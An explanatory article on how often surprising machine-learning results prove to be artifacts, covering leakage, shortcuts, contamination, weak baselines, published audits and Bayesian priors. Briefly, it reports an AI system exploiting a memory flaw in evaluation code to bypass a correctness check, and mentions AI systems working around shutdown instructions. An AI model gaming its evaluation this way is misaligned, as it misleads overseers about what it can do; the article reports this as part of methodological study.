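# Estimating how often surprising machine-learning results turn out to be artifacts

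## What counts as a surprising result, an artifact and a base rate

A surprising result is one that informed people thought unlikely, such as a machine-learning system diagnosing a disease from an unpromising scan, settling an old conjecture, or working around an instruction to shut down. Some of these results are artifacts, meaning that something in the data, code, test or report produced them without the ability, discovery or motive claimed. The artifact prior is the probability that a surprising result is an artifact, judged from its type before anyone has investigated the particular case. The natural way to estimate it is from past results of the same type, but this requires care in deciding which results to include and which of them to count as artifacts.

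Suppose a team has 2,000 chest scans, half from patients with a lung disease and half from healthy people. The team uses 1,600 of them, the training set, to train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to tell sick people from healthy ones. It then tests the classifier on the other 400, the test set, which were not used in training. The classifier gets 99% of these right, where lung specialists had expected about 70%. A technician then points out that every sick patient was scanned on a machine on the ward, and every healthy person on a different machine at a screening clinic. The ward machine leaves a slightly darker border on its scans. The classifier has learned to recognise that border, and at a hospital that scans everyone on one machine, it does no better than chance.

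The border is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the dataset but has nothing to do with the claimed ability. The held-out test set did not expose it because the training and test scans came from the same two machines. Other errors could also have produced the 99% accuracy. If many patients had several scans each and the team split the scans at random between the training and test sets, the classifier could have matched test scans to training scans of the same people. That would be leakage, which occurs when a model receives information in training or evaluation that it would not have in real use. A bug in the scoring script could also have inflated the result, for example by silently dropping every scan on which the classifier had low confidence, even if the data were sound.

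Something close to the two-machine story has happened. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The models identified the type of scanner with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When the team matched fracture patients with controls on personal traits and on hospital variables such as the scanner, the AUC for fractures fell to 0.52. The problem persists in larger models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of ten pathology models in which the medical centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from the output of nine of them, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness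 and downstream performance* (2026) still treats scanner and staining differences as a problem for the whole field.

A result counts as surprising when informed people gave it a low probability beforehand, preferably in writing. For example, Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 16 April 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom put the question on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, and he thought AI would eventually make progress on a couple of the ten. About a month later an AI system disproved Erdős's conjectured bound. Bloom admits in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he had not expected it so soon. Few surprises have a dated record like this. More often people reconstruct their expectations after seeing the result, when hindsight can distort them.

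### Kinds of artifact

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, sort leakage into eight types. These range from duplicates that appear in both the training and the test set to inputs that reveal the answer, as when one study let its model use blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. They also include test sets that differ from the population the claim is about, so the two-machine classifier would probably qualify. Counts are clearer, though, if shortcuts are kept separate from leakage.

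*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) includes among its examples pen marks next to skin lesions and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors use drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a model that spots drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed.

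Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It is a constant concern with large language models because they train on much of the public internet. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases and translations as contamination, as well as exact copies. Test questions can enter through scraped benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that work through the answers, or practice data used in later training stages. A developer may also add them deliberately to raise a score.

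Coding and analysis errors can invalidate a result even when the samples are sound. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed a study that had linked microbes to 33 types of cancer. The study's classifiers distinguished the cancers with near-perfect accuracy, but most of the supposedly bacterial sequences were human. A later processing step had also added an artificial signature to the data, even for microbes that the sequencing had not detected.

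A weak baseline is an older method that was run with bad settings or was the wrong one to compare against. The new system's score may be accurate but look remarkable only because the baseline was weak. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) describes this in work on the equations of fluid flow, where weak baselines make results look better than they are and reporting bias hides the negative ones.

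A harness is the software, prompts and environment used to test a model, and a fault in it can let a model score without doing the task. The company Sakana AI claimed that its AI system made graphics-chip code run 10 to 100 times faster. It then conceded in a statement that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reproduces the statement.

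A model can read an ambiguous instruction in a way the tester did not intend. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists underspecified requirements, contradictions and infeasible tasks among the defects in tests of AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. Such wording can make an easy success look hard, or make ordinary compliance look like defiance. Faults in harnesses and instructions can also make a strong agent score too low. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can happen when grading is brittle or a harness blocks valid strategies.

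Finally, a "new" discovery may already be in the literature. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) recall in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Erdős problem 333 drew attention on social media as "solved" by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro when a published solution already existed. In such a case the mathematics may be correct, and the model may even have found it independently, but the claim that the result is new is false.

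### Three verdicts

A debunking is a published finding that a particular result was an artifact. Debunkings support at least three different conclusions about the original result, though readers tend to treat them all as showing that it was false.

In some cases the effect vanishes. The hip-fracture detector did no better than chance once Badgeley and colleagues had matched the patients. Kapoor and Narayanan found something similar in civil-war prediction, where several papers had claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In every one of them leakage invalidated the claim. (What vanished there was the advantage. The models could still predict.)

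In other cases, the effect shrinks. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt popular COVID-19 classifiers using chest X-rays whose positive and negative images came from different sources. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports a fall in AUC from 0.96 on the original source to 0.63 on an unseen one. The remaining performance is only an upper limit on the real effect. DeGrave and colleagues note that some shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or position, carry over to new hospitals, and conclude that genuine signs of disease explained a minority of the performance.

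In other cases the effect is real but means something narrower than it first appears to. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the public database had not marked as solved. That is a useful literature search, but it would be an artifact if described as "ten open problems solved".

Finding a flaw in a study is often mistaken for showing that its result is an artifact. Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list of failures on a Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, and caution there that a failure does not make a claim wrong. It may only mean that the evidence falls short of the accepted standard. The effect is then unproven, and somebody has to repeat the analysis without the flaw to find out whether it holds. The flaw may turn out to be harmless,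 since Roth (2026) found in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that some kinds of leakage barely change the score. Some results also pass when they are tested for artifacts. Badgeley and colleagues put another team's fracture detector through a similar matching test, with fewer variables to match on, and its AUC stayed at 0.99.

The base rate is the share of a defined class of results that are artifacts, so it depends on which outcomes count as artifacts. Suppose investigators repeat all ten surprising results in a collection. Two vanish, three shrink, two hold with a narrower meaning, one has a flaw that makes no difference, and two have no flaw. The base rate is 20% if only the results that vanish count as artifacts, and 80% if every result with a flaw counts.

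| What counts against a result | Cases out of ten | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The effect vanishes | 2 | 20% |
| It vanishes or shrinks | 5 | 50% |
| It vanishes, shrinks or means something narrower | 7 | 70% |
| The study has any flaw | 8 | 80% |

Quoting the 80% as "the share that was false" overstates the share that vanished by a factor of four. By definition, a result with a harmless flaw is not an artifact, because the flaw did not produce the result, while a result that turns out to have a narrower meaning is one if people made the broad claim. The definition does not settle the case of a result that shrinks. A sensible test there is whether what remains would still have surprised the same people. If specialists expected 70% and the original result was 99%, a corrected figure of 95% should surprise them about as much, but 72% hardly at all.

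### Numerator, denominator and reference class

The numerator of a base rate is the number of artifacts under a stated verdict. The denominator is the number of results that could have turned out to be artifacts, including those that nobody checked and those that held up. A collection of debunked results provides only the numerator. Finding the denominator requires an audit, which checks a defined set of studies, tasks or transcripts whether or not any of them looked suspicious. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered known errors from 17 fields, so they present their total as a lower bound.

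These choices can greatly change the estimated rate. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 Erdős problems that the database listed as open. Human graders judged 63 of its answers technically correct, but 50 of those solved a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, five seemed to be new and eight had solutions already in the literature. So 79% of the technically correct answers (50 of 63) missed the intended question, and 92% (58 of 63) were not new solutions to it. Among answers to the intended question, 62% (8 of 13) were already known. Dividing the 13 by 700 gives about 2%, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating that as a success rate, because the 13 include both proofs and solutions found in the literature, and the 700 problems were counted as open based on the database's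 labels, without an independent check.

A reference class is the group of past results to which someone compares a new one. A fracture detector belongs to many reference classes, including machine-learning studies, radiology classifiers, classifiers trained on one hospital's archive, and classifiers with an AUC above 0.95. Each class has its own base rate, and arithmetic cannot determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but may contain only a handful of results.

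Reference classes also go out of date. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 mathematical research questions that were still open when 2026 began and for which they located a solution. According to the solution materials, an AI system supplied the key mathematics for 55 of them. The 92% figure from the previous December would be a poor guide to those solutions. Similarly, a base rate for academic classifier results (published studies whose claim rests on how accurately a trained model predicts labels in a dataset) need not hold for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

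### Bayes' rule in odds form

A base rate from a suitable class can serve as the prior. Evidence about the particular case then moves it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. The rule is simplest with odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. Then:

odds of an artifact after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

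The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the result is an artifact than if it is genuine.

If the invented lung classifier has a 20% prior probability of being an artifact, testing it at another hospital can raise or lower that figure. In this example, accuracy would collapse there for 60% of artifacts and 10% of genuine results, since a real ability can also fail on unfamiliar equipment. A collapse therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds of an artifact from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. If accuracy holds up, the likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 90%, or 4/9, and the odds fall to 1:9, a probability of 10%. Good performance at a second hospital lowers the suspicion without removing it because, as DeGrave and colleagues pointed out, some shortcuts also work at other hospitals.

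With a prior of 50%, the same collapse would have raised the probability to 86%. Two people who agree about what a test showed can still disagree about the result if they started from different base rates.

### What the number is for

The prior probability that a surprising result is an artifact determines how much to check the result and how far to believe it in the meantime. If a check takes a week and is sure to catch an artifact, while acting on a false result wastes twenty weeks, the check is worth doing whenever the probability of an artifact exceeds 1 in 20. Yao and colleagues apply such a prior in their procedure. Their benchmark includes 90 open problems, and if the proof-checking software accepts a model's solution to one of them, they treat an error in the formal statement as the more likely explanation and review the statement before making any claim.

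If people set the prior probability of an artifact too low, they believe false results, as with the cancer microbes. If they set it too high, they dismiss real ones, and this mistake is harder to notice because it doesn't lead to a retraction. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists tacitly believed to be almost impossible. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it remained high on outside datasets. Anyone who knew the history of scanners and chest drains would have suspected a shortcut, and the team looked for one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and the distribution of diseases 0.61, while age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Models trained on images from a single hospital, or from a single type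 of equipment, could still predict race.

This result is still disputed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 500,000 heart-ultrasound videos from two medical centres and attributes such predictions to confounders, which are other variables correlated with race. If the same is true of X-rays, the result means something narrower than it first seemed. The models can still predict a patient's race, though, and a hospital that uses them has reason to know this, whatever cue they rely on.

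## How often audits find serious flaws in published machine-learning studies

Auditors choose a set of papers before checking them and report how many passed, so their counts can be used to calculate a rate of serious flaws. A collection of debunked results can't provide that rate. If someone draws 100 papers at random from a field and finds a serious flaw in 30 of them, the rate for the whole field is probably between 22% and 40%. This estimate applies to the field's published papers in general, not specifically to those with surprising results.

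A flaw counts as serious here if it could by itself have inflated the reported score. Testing a model on patients whose data were used to train it is therefore a serious flaw, but withholding the code is not. Most auditors do not do the reanalysis that would show whether a flaw actually inflated the score.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's list

Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running list at Princeton of papers that found leakage in some field. The list covers research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, and leaves out work on new learning methods, engineering applications and prediction contests. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 22 such papers from 17 fields, with 294 affected studies in total. The online version, last updated in May 2024, lists 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected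 studies. The total grew because they added papers to the list, so the growth isn't evidence that errors became more common.

The list's total of 648 flawed papers can't be turned into a rate, because only 20 of its 41 rows also give the number of papers reviewed. Those 20 rows add up to 560 flawed papers out of 1,014, or 55%. The other 21 rows account for the remaining 88 flawed papers. Seven of those 21 are effectively debunkings, since each covers a single paper.

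All the flaws in the table below are leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's broad sense. Where there is no train-test split, researchers have tested a model on the data it learned from. Shared preprocessing means that they cleaned or filled in the training and test data together, which let information pass between the two. Feature selection on test data is subtler. A team might have 20,000 gene measurements for each of 100 patients, keep the 20 genes that best track a disease across all 100, and then set some of the patients aside for testing. Some of those genes track the disease only by chance, but they still look predictive in the test patients because those patients' data helped select them. Test data are not independent if, for example, scans of one patient fall on both sides of the split. Temporal leakage occurs when a model learns from data from after the events it has to predict. An illegitimate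 feature reveals the answer, as the blood-pressure drugs did in the hypertension study. Sampling bias makes the test unrepresentative, as when a study of autism leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

| Field and year of review | Flawed / reviewed | Share | Flaws recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations, 2001 | 15 / 15 | 100% | No train-test split |
| Satellite imaging, 2019 | 17 / 17 | 100% | Test data not independent |
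| Law, 2023 | 156 / 171 | 91% | Illegitimate features, temporal leakage, test data not independent |
| Medicine, 2021 | 21 / 24 | 88% | Feature selection on test data, test data not independent, sampling bias |
| Radiology, 2022 | 39 / 50 | 78% | No split, shared preprocessing, feature selection on test data, illegitimate features, sampling bias |
| Computer security, 2022 | 22 / 30 | 73% | No split, shared preprocessing, illegitimate features, others |
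| Molecular biology, 2022 | 13 / 18 | 72% | Test data not independent |
| Molecular biology, 2012 | 42 / 59 | 71% | Test data not independent |
| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 48 / 71 | 68% | Feature selection on test data |
| Genomics, 2022 | 23 / 41 | 56% | Feature selection on test data |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 53 / 100 | 53% | No split, shared preprocessing |
| Tractography (mapping nerve fibres), 2019 | 2 / 4 | 50% | No split |
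| Medicine, 2023 | 27 / 65 | 42% | No split |
| Medicine, 2012 | 27 / 71 | 38% | No split |
| IT operations, 2021 | 3 / 9 | 33% | Temporal leakage |
| Political science, 2023 | 4 / 12 | 33% | Shared preprocessing, illegitimate features, temporal leakage |
| Radiology, 2021 | 16 / 62 | 26% | No split, duplicates, sampling bias |
| Medicine, 2024 | 3 / 15 | 20% | No split |
| Software engineering, 2018 | 11 / 58 | 19% | Temporal leakage |
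| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 18 / 122 | 15% | Test data not independent |
| **All 20** | **560 / 1,014** | **55%** | |

Law accounts for a sixth of the papers reviewed and more than a quarter of the flawed ones. Without it, the share of flawed papers falls to 404 of 843, or 48%. Giving every review equal weight yields 56%. "About half" fairly describes the middle of the table, but it is a poor guide to any one field because the shares range from 15% to 100%.

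The kind of flaw does not explain this spread. In the five reviews that reported only a missing train-test split, the share of papers affected ranges from 20% to 100%. In the four that reported only non-independent test data, it ranges from 15% to 100%. Probably the fields really do differ, and the reviewers also differed in how they chose papers and how strictly they judged them. The individual audits show how much the reviewers' choices can matter.

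### What the auditors count as a flaw

Radiology appears twice in the table, at 26% in 2021 and 78% in 2022. The gap probably reflects differences between the two reviews rather than a tripling of the error rate in a year. The 2022 row includes shared preprocessing, feature selection on test data and illegitimate features, none of which appears in the 2021 row, and reviewers who look for more kinds of error usually find more errors. The two reviews may also have covered quite different parts of radiology.

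In law, the count depends on what each paper claimed. Kapoor and Narayanan note that judging whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the field and can depend heavily on the problem. For example, a model might use the text of a court's judgment to identify the winning side. The text is an illegitimate feature if the model's developers claim to forecast rulings, because nobody has it before the ruling, but it is legitimate if they claim only to sort old rulings into categories. A reviewer who reads "predict" strictly will therefore fail papers that a lenient one would pass, and 156 of 171 is a count of papers whose evidence fell short of the claim as the reviewer understood it.

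The neuropsychiatry row is less open to interpretation. It comes from *Establishment of Best Practices for Evidence for Prediction* (Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux, 2020), which describes problems in studies that try to predict psychiatric and neurological conditions, or responses to treatment, from data such as brain scans and genomes. The flaws behind the 53 of 100 are basic, because a model with no separate test data has not yet predicted anything.

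*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences, on subjects such as malware detection and network intrusion, and checked each for ten pitfalls. Two reviewers independently read each paper, its appendices and any accompanying data or code, then discussed it with a third reviewer present who could settle disputes. If they could not agree whether a pitfall was present or only partly present, they recorded it as partly present. The reviewers revised their criteria twice and rechecked the finished reviews each time. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and values above 0.8 count as reliable.

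Every one of the 30 papers had at least three of the ten pitfalls, but this does not show that all 30 reported inflated scores. Some pitfalls, such as evaluating a system only in the laboratory or neglecting attacks on the system itself, need not inflate a score. At least 73% of the papers, the 22 of 30 in the table, were wholly or partly affected by "data snooping", Arp and colleagues' term for training a model with data it would not have in practice. In 90%, the data did not properly represent the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan also count an unrepresentative test set as leakage, so by their definitions the security row could arguably be 27 of 30. Shortcuts were present in only 20%, but this was one of the pitfalls that reviewers had most trouble ruling out from the text, because some papers made no attempt to explain what the model was responding to.

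Arp and colleagues also surveyed 135 authors whose papers they had audited. The 49 who replied covered 13 of the 30 papers. All of them accepted that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and on average they agreed with 63% of the findings. They estimated an average of 2.77 pitfalls in their own work, while the auditors had found at least three in every paper. People who reply to such a survey are probably more sympathetic to it than those who don't, but their answers are still a useful check on the audit, and few audits include one.

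The most careful recent audit concerns software defect prediction, which tries to identify the parts of a program likely to contain bugs. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) searched a large database of refereed publications for experiments from 2019 to 2023. They put the search results in random order within each year and screened them until they had 20 relevant papers per year. One extra paper, used to train the reviewers, brought the total to 101. Two people read each paper and checked it for nine issues.

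| Issue | Papers out of 101 |
|---|---|
| No link to the code | 82 |
| Misleading performance measures | 68 |
| Average results given without their spread | 59 |
| Paper behind a paywall | 50 |
| No comparison with guessing | 43 |
| Too little detail to reproduce the work | 42 |
| No link to the exact data | 34 |
| No test on unseen data, or unclear whether there was one | 31 |
| Many statistical tests without correction | 18 |

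Only one paper had none of these issues, and the median was four. The resulting figure of 99% of papers flawed is accurate but useless as a prior, because it counts issues such as a paywall, which cannot make a classifier look better than it is. The row that corresponds to leakage is the missing test on unseen data. Of the 31 papers in that row, 24 had no such test and seven had descriptions too unclear to tell. The same audit therefore supports a rate of 99%, 31% or 24%, depending on what counts as a flaw.

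The 31% probably underestimates leakage. Destefanis and colleagues checked only whether the researchers had tested on unseen data, so a paper with duplicates in both the training and test data would pass. Relying on accuracy and failing to compare results with guessing are also more serious flaws than they look. If 5% of a program's components are defective, a model that labels every component sound is 95% accurate, yet 38 of the 97 papers on classifiers used accuracy. Without a comparison with guessing, readers cannot tell whether such a score means anything. Destefanis and colleagues cite an earlier review by Yao and Shepperd in which 16 of 33 studies contained at least one result worse than random.

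They found no improvement over the five years. Journal papers had slightly fewer issues than conference papers overall, but the difference disappeared for issues of experimental design alone. Citation counts didn't help identify sound papers either.

In radiomics, which turns medical images into long lists of measurements for a model to work on, the share of flawed studies depends heavily on which flaw is counted. *Slice-level vs. volumetric radiomics for molecular subtyping of breast cancer* puts the share that misapply feature selection at about 10–15% of studies that rely on cross-validation alone (repeatedly dividing one dataset into training and test parts). *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites an examination of 116 studies published in seven leading journals in 2023, of which only 10.3% had trained on enough patients. The median shortfall was 268 patients. Too small a sample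 makes a high score less trustworthy, but it doesn't show that anything leaked.

### How the auditors choose the papers

The defect-prediction audit stands out because it used a random sample. Each relevant paper had a known chance of selection, so the 31% has a margin of error, roughly 23% to 40% for the estimated 1,585 such experiments in the database. Arp and colleagues chose their 30 papers as representative examples from top conferences. Those papers may well give a fair picture of prominent work in security, but there is no way to calculate how far they differ from the field as a whole.

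An audit with an unusually good result shows how much selection can affect these rates. In *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 studies from 2025 that applied machine learning to scans relevant to neurosurgery. They judged the risk of leakage to be low in 85 of them, or 93%. Even if the other six were all flawed, the rate would be 7%, less than half the lowest figure in Kapoor and Narayanan's list.

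Part of the explanation is how Sulaimanov and colleagues searched. Their query required at least one of the terms "bias", "external validation", "generalizability", "reproducibility" and "data leakage". Researchers who write about external validation have usually done some, and 69 of the 91 studies had. The 7% rate therefore describes papers by researchers who were already thinking about such problems. Some of the improvement may be real, since warnings about leakage had been circulating in medical imaging for years by 2025, but this review cannot distinguish better practice from the effect of the search terms. The same studies did poorly in other ways. Only 17 compared the model with human experts, and only 28 reported whether its predicted probabilities matched how often the outcome occurred.

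Kapoor and Narayanan's list has the opposite bias. It includes only reviews that found errors, so a review that found all 60 of its papers sound would not appear. Adding the neuroimaging review to the 20 rows, with its six doubtful papers counted as flawed, lowers the share of flawed papers from 55% to 51%. Adding the defect-prediction audit, with 31 of its 101 papers counted as flawed, brings the total to 597 of 1,206, just under half. Those changes are small, but nobody knows how many other reviews with reassuring results are missing. If they covered another 1,000 papers and found 7% flawed, the combined rate would be about 30%.

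The choice of which fields to audit is also biased. Reviewing a hundred papers line by line takes months, and researchers are more likely to do this in a field where they already suspect problems. Kapoor and Narayanan's total is a lower bound on the number of affected papers, but not on the share affected, because reviewing more fields would also increase the number of papers examined.

### Reading a paper and recomputing its results

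Most of the reviews behind the list involved reading papers without examining the code or data, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect that this hid errors. In their own review of 12 papers on predicting civil war, they found leakage in four, and none of those errors was visible from the text. Had they only read the papers, they would have found no leakage, and their review would not have made the list.

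Auditors often have to rely on a paper's written account because they can't get the code. Only 19 of the 101 defect-prediction papers linked to their code, and among the 67 papers with any links, 24 had at least one that no longer worked. Sulaimanov and colleagues likewise judged leakage from the studies' descriptions of their methods, and they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler forms. This kind of audit assesses the procedure as described, so a team that writes "we split the data by patient" but makes a mistake in the script will pass.

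Arithmetic can reveal some errors without any code. Suppose a paper tests a classifier on 100 sick and 100 healthy people, and reports that it correctly identified 95% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, with an overall accuracy of 90%. That would be 95 and 80 correct answers, or 175 out of 200, so the accuracy should be about 88%. Rounding can't explain the difference, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different experiment. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turned this idea into a general method for yes-or-no classifiers.

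The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) automates such tests. A user enters the reported scores, how precisely the paper reports them, and details of the experiment, such as the make-up of the dataset and how the researchers divided it. For a single test set, the program in effect checks every possible count of right and wrong answers to see whether any would yield the reported scores. Scores averaged over many test sets need a different method because there are too many combinations to check.

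Destefanis and colleagues report that when Fazekas and Kovács applied consistency checks to 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing, about 30% failed. Some of Destefanis's team had earlier found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 defect-prediction papers, and many others reported too little to be checked. A failed check is strong evidence that something in the paper is wrong, but the problem can be trivial. Fazekas and Kovács list typing errors among the causes, along with undisclosed ways of averaging over repeated splits. A misprint in a table seldom makes a surprising result an artifact. Passing the checks is almost no evidence that a result is free of leakage or shortcuts, because a classifier that has learned to recognise a hospital's scanner will still produce consistent scores.

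Consistency checks cannot reveal a weak baseline either. *NIPS* (2018), a review of the supervised-learning literature, found that 91% of papers reported no random-guess baseline and only 55% reported a state-of-the-art one. A reader can count missing baselines from the text, but judging whether a reported baseline is too weak requires knowing how fast the older method can be made to run.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* audited attempts to use machine learning to speed up the solution of the equations that govern fluids and related systems. It aimed to include every paper that compared a machine-learning solver's speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 papers it found, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method. The reviewers checked whether each of these 76 compared the two methods at equal accuracy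 or equal running time, since any numerical method gets faster if it is allowed to be less accurate, and whether the standard method was an efficient one for the problem. Sixty of the 76 (79%) failed at least one of these checks, two were doubtful and 14 passed. When the reviewers were unsure whether a paper met a requirement, they generally gave it a pass.

The reviewers also ran a stronger baseline themselves for ten of the papers. It was at least 100 times faster than the paper's own baseline in nine cases, and it beat the machine-learning solver in seven. The ten were mainly well-known papers on simpler versions of the equations, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for the rest. Even so, the 79% figure has firmer support than most of those in Kapoor and Narayanan's list, because the reruns confirmed that the faults the reviewers had found by reading were real.

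None of these audits reran the code for a random sample of papers. The true share of machine-learning studies with a serious flaw could therefore be higher than 55%, because readers miss some errors, or lower, because the list leaves out sound papers.

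## How often the flaw accounts for the result

A paper can contain leakage and still be right. To get from the share of papers with a flaw to the share of results that are artifacts, multiply by the probability that the flaw suffices, meaning that the finding disappears once someone removes the flaw:

share of results explained by a flaw = share of papers with the flaw × probability that the flaw suffices

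If 50% of papers have a flaw, and the flaw is enough to produce the result in 30% of those papers, it accounts for 15% of all the results. Audits measure only the share of papers with a flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan (2021), in *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, point out that the original claims might survive correction, at least in a weaker form. Researchers can estimate how likely a flaw is to produce the result by adding a known leak to a clean analysis and measuring how far the score rises, or by removing the leak from a published study and checking how much of the result remains.

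### Adding leaks to clean data

Roth analysed 2,047 datasets both correctly and with a single leak added, keeping the same split between training and test data. Each dataset was a table with one row per case and a yes-or-no answer to predict. The median dataset had about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. Most of the models were logistic regressions or random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

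The outcome was the difference in AUC between the two analyses. AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs that a model ranks correctly, so a leak that raises it by 0.04 makes the model appear to rank four more pairs in every hundred correctly. Differences below 0.003 could be noise, because changing only the random seed, which sets a program's random choices, shifts a random forest's AUC by about that much.

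| Leak | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Fitting scalers and similar steps on all the data | 0.005 or less |
| Deciding when to stop training by the test score | +0.008 |
| Choosing an algorithm by its test score | +0.013 |
| Choosing the best of 10 model settings by test score | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random seeds | +0.045 |
| Copying test rows into the training data, 10% duplicated | +0.013 to +0.026 |
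| The same, at the most extreme settings | more than +0.07 |

A scaler puts columns on a common scale, for example by subtracting each column's average. Including test rows in that average has little effect, although textbooks warn against it, because a few hundred extra rows hardly change the average and give the model no information about the answers. Including test rows in one chain of three such steps lowered the AUC by 0.007. Leaks have larger effects when they let the test answers influence the model or the choice of model. Copied rows help most when a model can memorise individual cases, so they inflated the scores of decision trees far more than those of logistic regression.

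The effects of two other leaks in the study depend heavily on the data. Selecting features before splitting the data added 0.001 on ordinary tables, but 0.018 on average on tables with more than one column for every ten rows, and up to 0.10 when there were about as many columns as rows. Splitting at random when the data change over time added 0.023 on average across 14 datasets with genuine dates, but nothing on 92 datasets of currency prices, where Roth had expected no exploitable pattern.

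These figures cannot simply be added up for a paper with several flaws. When Roth combined four leaks, the total effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 92% of datasets. The figure for seeds is also uncertain. In a second experiment, the gain from picking the best of 10 seeds was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. Roth also planted the leaks deliberately, so accidental ones could have larger or smaller effects.

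### Why choosing on test data matters less in large datasets

A model's test score depends partly on its ability and partly on which cases happened to end up in the test set. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true AUC of 0.80, and luck typically moves each score by 0.03 in either direction. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the ten will score about 0.846 on average, so a researcher who reports only that score overstates the AUC by about 0.046. The effect of luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases, so with four times as many cases it moves each score by 0.015, and the overstatement falls to about 0.023.

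Roth cut datasets down to different sizes and measured how much reporting the best of ten seeds added. The gain was 0.137 at 50 rows, 0.084 at 200 and 0.059 at 2,000, but only 0.007 at 5,000. Under the square-root rule, it would still have been about 0.037 at 5,000 rows. The figures for 5,000 rows and above come from a different group of datasets, those with at least 10,000 rows, which probably explains part of the drop. The effect clearly shrinks as datasets grow, but the size at which it becomes negligible is less certain.

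Choosing the best of several model settings adds 0.115 at 50 rows and still adds 0.035 at 100,000. Roth measured this gain against a setting picked at random, and some settings really are better than others, so the gain that remains at large sizes isn't leakage. Assuming that seeds differ only by luck, Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at 2,000 rows and 8% at 100,000.

Copied rows also inflate results more in small datasets. When one answer is rare, researchers often balance the data by duplicating the rare cases. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, copies of the same case can end up in both. This mistake added 0.247 to the score at 50 rows and 0.069 at 2,000, so it can explain a dramatic result from 50 patients but only a modest one from 2,000.

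### A second benchmark

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran a smaller test of the same kind on six public and two synthetic datasets. Sharma tested five leaks on each dataset, using three types of model and five random splits, which gave 600 comparisons between a clean and a leaky analysis. Sharma treated the eight datasets as the independent units when calculating confidence intervals, because repeated runs on one dataset are not separate evidence.

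| Leak | Average change in AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all data | +0.024 | 0.006 to 0.049 |
| Feature selection on all data | +0.019 | 0.006 to 0.034 |
| Copying 20% of test rows into the training data | +0.015 | 0.004 to 0.028 |
| Scaling on all data | 0.000 | −0.001 to 0.000 |
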